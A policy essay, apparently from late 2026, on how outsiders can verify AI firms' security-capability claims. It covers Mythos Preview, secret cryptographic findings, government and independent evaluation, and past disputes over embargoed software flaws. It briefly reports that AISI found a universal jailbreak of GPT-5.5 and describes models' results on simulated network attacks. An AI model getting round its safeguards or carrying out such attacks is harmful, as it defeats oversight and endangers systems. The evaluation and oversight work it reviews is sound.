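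The danger of revealing unpatched flaws justifies withholding the list of flaws, but not the false-alarm rate. Schneier and Lie wanted that rate because researchers had found that similar models caught nearly every real bug but also reported plausible flaws in code that was already correct. In AI Now Institute's *Safety first puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin*, Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist, noted that Anthropic also gave no comparison with existing automated tools. Neither the rate nor the comparison would help anyone break into a computer, so danger can't be the only reason Anthropic withheld information.

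Missing data weakens the critics' claims too. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) wrote in June that it was "just not true" that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and complained that Anthropic wouldn't release the details. A reader replied that without those details Schneier couldn't support his own claim either, which is fair.

In the newest case, Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December that researchers testing unreleased models at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies didn't name the algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. In *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents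 no 'immediate threat'*, Johnson (2026) notes that nobody had said whether the findings break the affected systems or only weaken the assumptions behind them. Without that information, people online speculated in increasingly dire terms, with some fearing that banks were days or weeks from being vulnerable.

The companies argue that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. Defenders can also follow the companies' main advice, to move to newer standards designed to resist quantum computers, without knowing the details of the weaknesses. But an organization needs to know how bad the weaknesses are to decide how much to spend on moving quickly. The public also can't yet judge how impressive the models' work was.

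### "Too dangerous to release" as marketing

Restricting access to a product can make it more attractive. *Communications lessons from Mythos on power, control and risk*, published by the public-relations trade outlet PRmoment, observes that limited access can make a product feel important and its maker seem responsible. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "fear-based marketing" and compared it to announcing a bomb, then offering to sell a bomb shelter for $100 million. flyingpenguin's *Claude Mythos & Project Glasswing Independent Security Assessment* (2026) adds that Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, at a valuation near $1 trillion, before anyone had verified its main claims.

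Altman runs a competitor, and OpenAI restricted a cybersecurity model of its own the same month. If having a motive were enough to refute a claim, Altman's accusation would fail. Scarcity is also a risky way to sell a product. PRmoment notes that reports of unauthorized access test the credibility of a company that builds its story around control, as happened with Mythos.

A motive to exaggerate does reduce how much an announcement should persuade anyone. In probability theory, a piece of evidence changes the odds of a claim like this:

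odds after the announcement = odds before × (chance of the announcement if the claim is true ÷ chance of the announcement if it is false)

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 40% chance that a new model can find flaws that no other model can. If the company would announce this whether or not it was true, the announcement isn't evidence either way, and she should stay at 40%. The company's motive for making the claim gives her no reason to drop to 10%.

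The missing false-alarm rate is a better reason for doubt. A company eager to impress investors would want to publish a good rate, so the omission is some evidence that the rate was poor or that nobody had measured it.

In April, Schneier's *On Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing* called the launch "very much a PR play" but also said the new models were more sophisticated at carrying out attacks. The writer and computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?*, concluded that people should almost entirely discount AI companies' claims until somebody independently verifies them. That is sound advice if it means ignoring the claims rather than assuming the opposite. Critics' evidence needs checking too. One of Newport's readers objected that two of the results he cited against Anthropic came from the same experiment, by the security company AISLE.

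### Government testers need permission too

Governments don't sell AI models, so their testers avoid some of these conflicts. In May, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, and that developers often supply versions with reduced or no safeguards. But SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* describes these evaluations as voluntary for every major US developer. CAISI is also the industry's main point of contact in the US government, which gives it another reason to stay on good terms with the companies.

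OpenAI's release of GPT-5.5 shows how a voluntary arrangement can leave a safety fix without proper independent testing. AISI found a universal jailbreak, a general technique for getting around the model's safeguards, after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but AISI couldn't properly test the final version of the safeguards. Transformer argued that the public therefore had only OpenAI's word that the released model was safe, and that OpenAI had no obligation to listen to AISI.

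Defenders can fairly answer that the test worked, because AISI found a serious weakness, the public learned about it, and OpenAI responded before release. But AISI had no power to insist on a second test. If developers tend to skip government testing when they expect bad results, the published evaluations will also make models look safer than they are. A single refusal can't establish such a pattern. Anthropic reportedly decided in September not to submit its latest model to AISI, but it could have had many reasons, and the voluntary arrangement didn't require it to give one.

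## The case for outside access as a legal right

AISI had no legal right to test the final safeguards on GPT-5.5, or to test Mythos 5.1 when Anthropic left the institute out. People who hold a third position on early-access programs see this lack of a legal right as the main fault. They accept that developers must keep some evidence secret and that only a few outsiders can examine it. They object that developers grant access as a favor, so they can choose who gets it and attach conditions. Kalkar and colleagues write that independent evaluation now relies on the goodwill of a small group of companies.

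A legal right to access could make evaluators more willing to publish unfavorable results, even if they had to keep just as much secret. Suppose an evaluator finds that most of the flaws a model reports are false alarms. She has to keep the real, unpatched flaws secret with or without a legal right. But if the law guarantees her access to the next model, she can publish the false-alarm rate without fear that the developer will invite someone else instead.

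The right would have to cover more than access to the models. Adan and colleagues argue that evaluators also need control over priorities, methods and publication, and some assurance that they can continue. In 2025, researchers from Kenya's AI Safety Institute joined an international test of AI agents. They wrote new tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation, and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing. The Kenyan researchers are listed as co-authors, but the published record doesn't show that Kenya ran any of the models, or whether its researchers could have repeated the tests themselves.

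### Four proposals

Reformers have proposed several ways to give outsiders more dependable access. The proposals differ in who chooses the evaluator, who pays and what the public learns.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the checker | Who pays | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary evaluation, as now | The developer | The developer or the evaluator | What the contract allows |
| Licensed verification organizations | An independent fund | AI companies, through compulsory fees | The result, its scope and its limits |
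| Graded audits | The developer, within rules against shopping for a friendly auditor | Usually the developer | A summary or redacted report, with a level of assurance |
| Protection for uninvited researchers | Researchers choose themselves | Researchers and their funders | What the researchers find |
| Shared flaw reporting | Anyone can report | Reporters give their own time; the center needs a funder | Flaws, once the affected companies have had time to respond |

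Independent verification organizations, or IVOs, would be licensed groups of experts who check whether an AI system meets set requirements. Kalkar and colleagues propose a design that takes most of the decisions away from the developer:

1. An oversight body decides which organizations qualify as IVOs.
2. A separately governed fund collects fees from AI companies, assigns an IVO to each evaluation and pays it.
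3. Before testing, the IVO writes down its question, its methods, the exact version of the system and the evidence it needs.
4. If the developer objects to a request, it proposes an alternative, and an arbitrator makes a binding decision.
5. The developer can dispute the findings or fix the problems, and the IVO tests the fixes.
6. The oversight body gets the full report, and the public gets a statement of the result and its limits.

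Under these rules, OpenAI's repair to GPT-5.5 would have undergone a second test. A developer couldn't get a clean result by withholding evidence, because the IVO could report that the evidence was insufficient. Each finding would apply only to the version and use that the IVO had tested, so a company couldn't use a good report on one model to advertise the next.

The fee has a precedent in American drug regulation. Since 1992, pharmaceutical companies have paid fees that fund the Food and Drug Administration's review of their clinical trials. Kalkar and colleagues want companies to pay for evaluations without choosing the evaluator, because a company that does both can switch to a more lenient one.

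*Frontier AI Auditing* pays more attention to how much an audit proves and proposes four AI Assurance Levels. At level 1, the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At level 2, they see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine risks across the whole company. Only at level 4 could auditors rule out that the company had deceived them about something important, and levels 3 and 4 aren't yet feasible. The paper recommends level 1 for frontier developers in general and level 2 soon for the most advanced.

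A label like this on an early-access announcement would show readers how deep the outside review had gone, and that no audit available today can rule out serious deception. An audit's conclusions would also expire automatically when the facts they depended on changed, for instance after a major update to the model.

The audit proposal is less definite about money. It would require auditors to disclose their financial ties and impose a waiting period on people who move between auditing and industry, but it only calls for urgent exploration of alternatives to having developers pay their auditors. Several contributors to the proposal work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which evaluate AI models and could expect more work if audits became compulsory.

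IVOs and auditors would still be a select group, while a safe harbor also covers researchers whom nobody invited. Researchers who probe models without permission risk losing their accounts or facing legal threats, as Adan and colleagues note. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposed that developers promise not to sue good-faith researchers or suspend their accounts for the research. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* also recommended safe harbors, to bring out information that developers don't disclose. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes protecting only those who follow established best practices, so that careless testers remain liable.

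A safe harbor would protect a researcher who tests a public model such as Fable 5, but it wouldn't give her access to a restricted one such as Mythos Preview. It would still let her check part of an exclusivity claim by running public models on the same code without fear of losing her account.

Longpre and colleagues (2025) borrowed more directly from software security in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. They proposed a standard form for reporting flaws in AI systems, disclosure programs at each developer with legal protection for those who report, and a shared center to pass reports on to everyone affected, roughly as CERT/CC does for software. A prompt that defeats one company's safeguards often works on another's, so a researcher who reports it to a single developer leaves the others exposed. *The California Report* proposed a related system for reporting harms after a model is in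 use, whereas flaw reports could come before anybody is hurt.

### The law in December 2026

Very little of this is compulsory yet. Some measures legislators have passed only set up a voluntary scheme, and some binding duties on developers haven't taken effect.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Provision on outside or government evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding | The European Commission can evaluate general-purpose models |
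| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | Signatories give outside evaluators "appropriate" access |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted; duty starts in 2028 | Large developers need a yearly independent audit |
| California SB 53 | Binding | Large developers disclose how far outside evaluators took part |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Enacted | The state designates IVOs and registers auditors; no developer has to use an IVO |
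| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted; voluntary pilot | Up to five IVOs assess AI systems |
| FRONTIER Act and MONITOR Act | Federal bills | IVOs evaluate models |
| SAFE AI Act | Federal discussion draft | Government evaluators work inside companies |
| June executive order | In force; voluntary for developers | Government reviews models before release |
| White House Accord | Pledge | Six companies hire external auditors |

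Europe has the strongest access law now in force. The AI Act requires companies that make the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them. Since August 2026, the Commission has also been able to evaluate a model itself, restrict its sale and fine the company up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But a university laboratory that doubts a company's announcement can't use these powers, which belong only to the Commission.

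The Code of Practice offers companies a way to show that they comply with the Act, but its standard for outside evaluators is loose. According to the January paper by Charnock and colleagues, "appropriate" access can mean best practice, the state of the art or "other more innovative processes", and the Code doesn't define these in practical terms. They suggest matching each phrase to a level of access. At the lowest level, evaluators send prompts and read answers, with little information about the model. At the middle level, they also see some of its internal workings, such as log-probabilities. At the highest level, they can inspect it fully and train it further. Until these terms are defined, a company can argue that the lowest level is enough. The Code does give outside evaluators a limited safe harbor, in that signatories promise not to retaliate against those who keep to certain rules.

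The EU's Digital Services Act is already a model for a right that researchers themselves can use. It lets them ask online platforms for data if they show that the request is necessary and proportionate to their research. A platform can propose other data or another means of access. Kalkar and colleagues base their dispute procedure on this law.

Illinois has gone furthest of the American states. From 2028, large frontier developers there must have independent auditors examine their catastrophic risk assessments every year. The auditors must be competent and financially independent of AI companies, but Kalkar and colleagues found that the law doesn't specify who decides whether they qualify. Connecticut relies on an incentive, giving companies that pass verification some support for their defense in civil lawsuits. Virginia has commissioned a study of independent verification organizations,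 and an Ohio bill to license them is pending.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and, for each new model, summaries of their risk assessments. They must state how far outside evaluators were involved, but they don't have to involve any. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) argues that California's choices in implementing the law will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad.

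*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals that members of Congress had put forward by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. That is a change from July, when the original FRONTIER Act was meant to set uniform national standards and avoid a patchwork of state rules (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

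Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would rely on independent verification organizations (IVOs) and set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would also use IVOs, but it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. That requirement would give developers who want to sell their models a strong reason to cooperate with the evaluators.

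The draft SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies deploy them, even internally. Internal deployment matters because a company can use a restricted model itself for months without releasing it publicly. The bill would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. Maloy is its only Republican backer. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would not start for 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider far too slow for AI.

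### What the White House has asked for

The Trump administration has relied on voluntary commitments. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) reports that an executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary government review of certain frontier models before release. The review may be less voluntary than it sounds, since Hashim and colleagues describe the approval requirement in the MONITOR Act as, in effect, a formal version of what the administration already does.

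On 29 September, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). The companies agreed to put controls on their models, have both an internal team and an independent outsider assess those controls, and give a board committee oversight of the process. Trump called the accord morally binding. It creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

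The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month. They also aim to have their board committees review compliance by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. Each company hires its own auditor, who reports to the company's board. For someone who thinks the problem is that developers grant access as a favor, the accord adds a checker but still lets the developer choose it.

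Even the binding measures are poorly suited to checking capability claims, because most of them concern catastrophic risk. An Illinois auditor will have to judge whether a company assesses such risks competently, but may have no reason to count the false alarms in a bug-finding program or test whether a cheaper model finds the same flaws. SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. That could cover some announcements, but it may not apply when a company exaggerates its lead over its rivals.

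### Too few evaluators

A right to inspect is of little use if hardly anyone is qualified to inspect. Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with AI companies' own staff and contractors. Many of these people share social circles and ideas about AI risk, so adding more of them might not add much scrutiny. No institution yet certifies AI evaluators. The EU Code allows for this shortage by excusing signatories that search for a qualified outside evaluator and can't find one.

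Supporters reply that compulsory audits would create the demand, and fees could pay for training. In the meantime, an oversight body could license each IVO only for work it can do, and let specialists work together. A firm could then evaluate AI tutors without being able to evaluate hacking models. This is a reasonable answer, but it takes time, as the delay in the SAFE AI Act shows, and models will change a great deal before the first Illinois audits in 2028. Verifying capability claims may take fewer people than a general audit system, since only a handful of companies make claims that outsiders can't check without special access.

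### Regulators who depend on industry

Legal rights could also shift dependence on the companies from evaluators to the officials who license them. Those officials need technical advice, and much of the expertise is in the companies, which also try to shape the rules. In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the government could act under the draft only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk, such as a cyberattack that could kill 50 or more people or cause $1 billion in damage.

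Kalkar and colleagues would limit this influence by separating roles. The body that licenses IVOs wouldn't conduct evaluations, companies would have no role in governing the fund that pays for them, and IVOs couldn't sell advice to the companies they evaluate. The licensing body would recheck some evaluations at random. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a similar "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation. But someone still has to appoint the people who run these bodies, and the industry could lobby over the appointments. A safe harbor should therefore accompany licensing, so that researchers whom no official selected could contradict the official findings, at least about public models.

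Legal authority can fail for more ordinary reasons. Kalkar and colleagues describe how Michigan's unemployment agency, which depended on an outside developer for data about its automated system, failed to give the state's Auditor General complete and timely information. The law would need to penalize delay as well as give AI evaluators a right to request information.

### Security risks

Giving more people deep access creates more ways for secrets to leak, as METR's near-misses in 2026 suggest. To reduce this risk, Charnock and colleagues propose safeguards from other industries. Evaluators could use temporary accounts that switch off automatically, read sensitive documents in a supervised room, and work through an interface that lets them study a model without copying it. The company could log what they open. Some newer tools are less ready. Secure enclaves, for example, let people analyze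 data without seeing it directly, but still require every party to be online at once.

These measures reduce the risk but don't remove it. The objection is stronger against a right for everyone than against a right for a few licensed evaluators. A law could keep the number of evaluators as low as it is today and still stop developers from choosing them. Kalkar and colleagues also propose that the oversight body screen evaluators' security and revoke the designation of any IVO that mishandles secrets.

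### Governments with secrets of their own

If a government took control from the developer, it might also prefer to keep the results secret. A model that finds flaws in other people's software is useful to intelligence agencies. The White House's June order, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, makes it US policy both to protect American technology from adversaries and to "cultivate America's advanced AI-enabled capabilities". An official evaluator might establish exactly what a model can do and have good reason, from the government's point of view, not to tell anyone.

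The cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found are an early example. After the 3 December meeting, the White House stated that officials and the companies had "reiterated the government's assessment" that the discoveries posed no immediate and widespread threat. The assessment may well be correct, but the public had to trust a government and two companies that had agreed among themselves what to disclose.

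The FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts partly avoid the problem by using IVOs instead of government testers. Kalkar and colleagues would also require a public statement after every evaluation, including the evaluation's limits, even when the full report stays confidential. That would work well for a claim of scale, because an IVO could publish how many flaws it confirmed in a random sample without describing any of them. It would work less well when the government wants to hide that a capability exists, because even a one-line statement would reveal it. An evaluator licensed by the Commerce Department would also be in a weak position to insist on publishing that statement.

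## Security flaws announced before outsiders could check them

Defenders and critics of early access disagree about whether claims made in secrecy usually turn out to be true. Software security offers some evidence. Researchers have often announced a flaw while withholding the details, and in several cases outsiders later learned enough to judge the claim. Disputes from 2006, 2008 and 2018 are over. The dispute over the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found in cryptography began in December 2026 and is still open.

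### Dan Kaminsky and the internet's address book

On 8 July 2008, many software makers released patches for a flaw that the researcher Dan Kaminsky had found in the Domain Name System (DNS), which turns names such as example.com into numeric addresses. Attackers could use the flaw to send people to false websites. CERT/CC had been working on the problem since March and had contacted roughly 150 vendors. Kaminsky kept the method secret and planned to explain it a month later at Black Hat, a security conference. CircleID's *DNS Flaw Leaked Prior to Set Date Patch* quotes him as saying that he wanted to press companies to patch without informing attackers.

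Some experts doubted that Kaminsky had found anything new. They already knew that an attacker could send a DNS server a forged answer. The server accepts an answer only if it carries the right one of 65,536 possible transaction numbers, so a single guess rarely works. If the genuine answer arrives first, the server stores it, often for hours, and the attacker has to wait before trying again. Thomas Ptacek of the firm Matasano Security wrote that Kaminsky's announcement was one of many about this old weakness. Prince (2008), in *DNS Protocol Flaw*, observed that many people had opinions although few knew the technical details.

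Bitdefender recounts that Kaminsky responded by privately telling some of his critics part of the secret. Ptacek then publicly withdrew his doubts. His support was more credible than a friend's would have been, because he had to admit that he had been wrong. Still, everyone else learned only that a competent person had changed his mind, and they couldn't examine his reasons.

They didn't have to wait the full month. On 21 July, the researcher Halvar Flake published a guess at the method. *Kaminsky's DNS Issue Leaked?* (natron, 2008), a post to a security mailing list, described the guess as close but incomplete. Matasano, which knew the answer from calls with Kaminsky, then published the missing part in a blog post. eWeek reported that the firm soon took the post down and that Ptacek apologized, explaining that it had appeared in error. Other people already had copies by then.

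The details showed that Kaminsky was right. An attacker could ask the server for names that don't exist, such as 1.example.com and 2.example.com. Each request gave the attacker a new chance to guess without waiting, and one success could redirect the whole of example.com. The patch made servers also vary the port, a kind of numbered channel, from which they sent each request. With about 16,000 possible ports, a single guess now had roughly one chance in a billion of succeeding. The doubters had recognized the old weakness but underestimated how much worse Kaminsky's method made it.

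At Black Hat in August, Kaminsky said that a remarkable number of organizations had installed the patch (Jackson, 2008, *DNS May Be Patched, but Danger Still Lurks*). Many of them had acted on a warning they couldn't check. The patches themselves were evidence, since competing companies rarely rewrite the same kind of software on the same day to fix a flaw that doesn't exist.

### The Apple Wi-Fi video

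David Maynor, of the security firm SecureWorks, and Jon Ellch had no such support from vendors when they presented a video of an attack on an Apple MacBook at Black Hat in August 2006. The attack used a flaw in a wireless card's driver, the software that operates the card. The card in the video came from another company, but Maynor claimed that Apple's own system had the flaw too. He said he had used the other card because Apple had "leaned on" the researchers not to show its built-in one, according to The Mac Observer's *Apple*. Maynor and Ellch didn't release their code.

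A writer at the research firm Securosis vouched for the researchers. In Securosis' *Mac Wi-FI*, he said that he had watched a private demonstration over live video, had asked detailed questions and knew the attack was real. His account was useful evidence about the attack in the video, but Apple's customers wanted to know whether a MacBook was vulnerable as Apple sold it. To test this, the blogger John Gruber offered to let the researchers keep a new $1,099 MacBook if they could hijack it. They never accepted the challenge, and the Securosis writer thought Gruber should drop it. Yet the test was sensible, because the researchers could have passed it without explaining their method.

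Both sides then made the facts harder to establish. SecureWorks posted a notice saying that the laptop in the video used another company's card. *Security Firm Disclaims Mac Hack Demo* (2006) presented this as a retreat, although the researchers had said the same from the start. Apple said SecureWorks had shown it no code relevant to Apple's products. In September, Apple patched flaws in its wireless drivers without crediting SecureWorks, as Naraine (2006) reported in *Apple Wi-Fi Flaw Disclosure Takes Bizarre Turn*. Apple credited an internal audit instead.

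In early 2007, Maynor said he had sent Apple recordings of the network traffic and helped it build a tool to find the flaws, according to Dark Reading's *Apple Flap Redux*. He also showed an email in which, he said, Apple had sent him a blog entry denying any threat to its laptops, to publish under his own name. He explained the long silence by saying that Apple had threatened to sue SecureWorks (The Register, 2007). That September, 13 months after the video, he published the technical details (eWeek, *Researcher Publishes Apple Wi-Fi Exploit Details*).

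Apple's drivers did contain serious flaws, but neither the patch nor the late article could prove that Maynor and Ellch had a working attack on Apple's built-in card in August 2006. They might have had one by then, or they might have found a real flaw in one product, guessed that Apple had a similar one and confirmed it later. A dated hash of their notes could have helped settle this.

### CTS Labs gives AMD one day

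In March 2018, two months after the processor flaws Meltdown and Spectre became public, a little-known Israeli company called CTS Labs announced 13 flaws in AMD processors and chipsets, about a day after telling AMD. CTS gave the flaws dramatic names such as Ryzenfall and Masterkey and described what attackers could do with them, but withheld the technical details needed to reproduce the attacks.

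CTS had hired the security firm Trail of Bits, at the firm's standard consulting rate, to review CTS's documents and attack code. Dan Guido, who runs Trail of Bits, publicly confirmed that the flaws were real and the code worked. His firm tested the code on actual hardware. It left the final judgment of the flaws' full impact to AMD and said that most users faced no immediate risk.

On the day of the announcement, the short seller Viceroy Research, which stood to profit if AMD's shares fell, argued in a published report that AMD was worth nothing and would have to file for bankruptcy. CTS warned in its legal notice that it might have a financial interest in the firms it wrote about. Many security experts saw the affair as an attempt to manipulate AMD's share price.

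A week later, AMD confirmed the flaws and promised patches within weeks. It pointed out that an attacker needed administrator access to use any of them, and that anyone with that access could already do great damage. CTS fairly replied that some of the flaws would let an intruder hide malicious software in the processor's security component, where ordinary security tools can't detect it, making a break-in worse and harder to clean up. Still, the flaws didn't come close to making AMD worthless, and the company didn't go bankrupt.

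CTS's chief technology officer, Ilia Luk-Zilberman, defended the one-day notice in an open letter. He argued that a finder should tell the public and the vendor at the same time, describing the impact but keeping the technical details secret until there is a fix. AI companies have since made several similar announcements. Luk-Zilberman admitted that the drawback was disbelief, and said that in hindsight he would have hired five outside checkers. They would have helped resolve doubts about whether the flaws were real, but would have done less to resolve those about severity unless CTS had also asked them to assess how an attacker would get administrator access in practice and what the flaws would add.

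### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

In the newest case, the public heard from governments before it heard from the companies. On 2 December, the US National Security Agency (NSA) told the operators of the country's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to quantum-resistant encryption. The NSA (2026) said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography now in use, and it called these, together with the older worry about quantum computers, a "significant threat". *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA and two other agencies said on the same day that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat".

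Both statements can be true. A foreign government can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them years later, which matters much more for military secrets than for a card payment. But together the statements were hard to act on. R Street Institute's *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (2026) notes that the NSA demanded immediate action and then listed steps that would take months or years, and that the steps were the same no matter how much urgency the discoveries added.

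In their joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI added that the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and had always existed, but they still named no algorithm. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the statement as part of a coordinated effort with the government to calm people after a week of mixed messages. Cryptocurrencies had plunged and shares in cybersecurity companies had soared while investors tried to understand the warnings.

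The plainest confirmation came from Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who told journalists that the discovery was "new" and "valid" and that he didn't expect criminals to be able to exploit it. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the center had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. Whitehouse referred questions about who had made it to the NSA. His statement is a second check only if British mathematicians went through the work themselves instead of relying on an American summary.

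*Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) reported that eight technology companies, including Amazon, Apple and Google, also backed the faster move to new encryption. A company could sensibly do that without having seen the discovery. Anthropic and OpenAI have provided better evidence by moving up the replacement of their own encryption, at their own expense, from several years away to the first half of 2027.

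In an ordinary embargo, the vendor confirms the flaw by patching it. The closest equivalent to a vendor here is NIST, which sets America's civilian encryption standards. NIST (2026) said it was confident in its post-quantum standards after assessing research that Anthropic had reported. The statement appears to refer to other work, which Anthropic had published on 30 November, according to *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026). But NIST is also reviewing whether its older standards are still adequate and intends to retire them sooner. This looks like a partial admission, though progress in quantum computing would also be a reason to do this.

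Soghoian, a privacy and security specialist, collects several attempts by outsiders to work out the rest from hints. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred from the algorithms the NSA had told operators to remove that the discovery may be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. Elliptic curves are a type of mathematics behind much of the web's encryption. Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him one such curve, P-256, was broken, but warned that cryptographers use "broken" differently from most people.

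Cryptographers call a scheme broken if anyone finds an attack noticeably faster than its designers promised, even if the attack would still take too long to carry out. The best publicly known attack on P-256 with ordinary computers takes about 2<sup>128</sup> steps. At a billion billion steps per second, a new method that took 2<sup>100</sup> steps would run for about 40,000 years, while one that took 2<sup>80</sup> steps would finish in two weeks. A mathematician could truthfully describe either result as a new and valid discovery of a weakness in P-256.

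In 2008, Ptacek could at least tell people that he had doubted Kaminsky and no longer did. Soghoian understands that the experts who know about the new discovery have sworn secrecy and risk losing access to further information if they speak. He also cites a 6 December Reuters report that the NSA had halted the AI companies' cryptography research and proposed rules for any future work. The proposed rules include security clearances and a "first look" for the agency at what the companies find. These rules would give the NSA even more influence over who can vouch for the next discovery.

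### HAWK and the value of an attack that anyone can run

Anthropic had handled an earlier cryptographic discovery differently. HAWK was a candidate for a new US standard for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described an attack on HAWK that researchers had found with Mythos Preview. The attack effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. The model completed the work in about 60 hours, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the day after Anthropic published.

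HAWK's designers had the strongest reason of anyone to find a mistake in the attack. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) why this kind of result is easy to check. The attack runs in a few hours against a weaker version of HAWK, so anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers keys and signs messages of their choice.

Some published results are harder to check. On the same day, Anthropic announced a faster attack on a shortened version of AES, a widely used cipher. The attack is still far too slow to run, so a checker has to follow the mathematics. A computer can verify a formal proof, but Green notes that human experts often still have to check that it proves the right statement.

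Anthropic could publish the HAWK attack safely because no working system depended on HAWK. The companies can't safely publish attacks on cryptography that protects the internet today. But outside review can change how serious an attack appears. Anthropic's papers of 30 November, from the same week, described a theoretical attack on the new quantum-resistant standards that sounded at least as alarming as the secret discovery. Within days, outside cryptographers had read them and judged the attack interesting but impractical. Nobody without a briefing can assess the secret discovery in this way.

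If the secret attack is practical, Anthropic and OpenAI could prove that it works without describing it. An outsider could create a new key and ask them to forge a signature with it, much as Gruber wanted to hand over a new laptop. But attackers would learn from a successful forgery which algorithm to study and that the effort was worthwhile. If the attack would take 40,000 years, the companies can't demonstrate it at full strength.

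### Why witnesses can confirm a flaw but not its severity

There was a real flaw behind each of the announcements by Kaminsky, Maynor and Ellch, and CTS Labs. This is not very surprising. A skilled witness can watch an attack work in an afternoon, and the vendor will soon find out whether there is anything to patch, so a researcher who invents a flaw can expect to lose her reputation within weeks.

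Severity depends on details that a witness may not see and the announcement may leave out, such as how quickly an attacker can retry, whether the built-in card has the same flaw, or whether the attacker needs an administrator's password first. People filled these gaps with whatever they already believed. Experts who had seen many minor DNS problems assumed that Kaminsky had found another, while a short seller assumed the worst about AMD. Withholding details can therefore make a flaw sound worse than it is, but it can also make a serious one sound routine, which is dangerous if people put off the patch.

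These cases can't show how often claims that outsiders can't yet check are true. People remember them because they caused a public fight, and a false claim that collapsed in a few days would have left much less of a record. There are also very few cases. Even if the three older ones were a random sample, all three would turn out true about 6% of the time if 60% of such claims were false.

An AI company also makes claims about its model's role in finding the flaws. Whitehouse confirmed that the discovery was valid, but not how much of the work a model had done. Anyone can run the HAWK code to confirm that the attack works, but that doesn't show how much help Mythos Preview had in finding it.

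## How well the claims for Claude Mythos Preview held up

Anthropic's April announcement gave outsiders far more to examine than the December statement on cryptography did. The company named several flaws that maintainers had already patched, let a government institute and about 50 partners use the model, and later published counts of what reviewers had confirmed. The evidence is strong that the flaws were real and fairly good that thousands of them were severe. The evidence that no other model could have found them is poor, although Mythos Preview was clearly better than other models at turning flaws into working attacks.

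### Tests of the model itself

The AI Security Institute (AISI) used the model directly and chose its own tests. In capture-the-flag challenges, a model has to break into a small system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time at the expert level, where no model had completed a challenge before April 2025.

AISI also ran The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company's network. The attack has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to taking over the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model.

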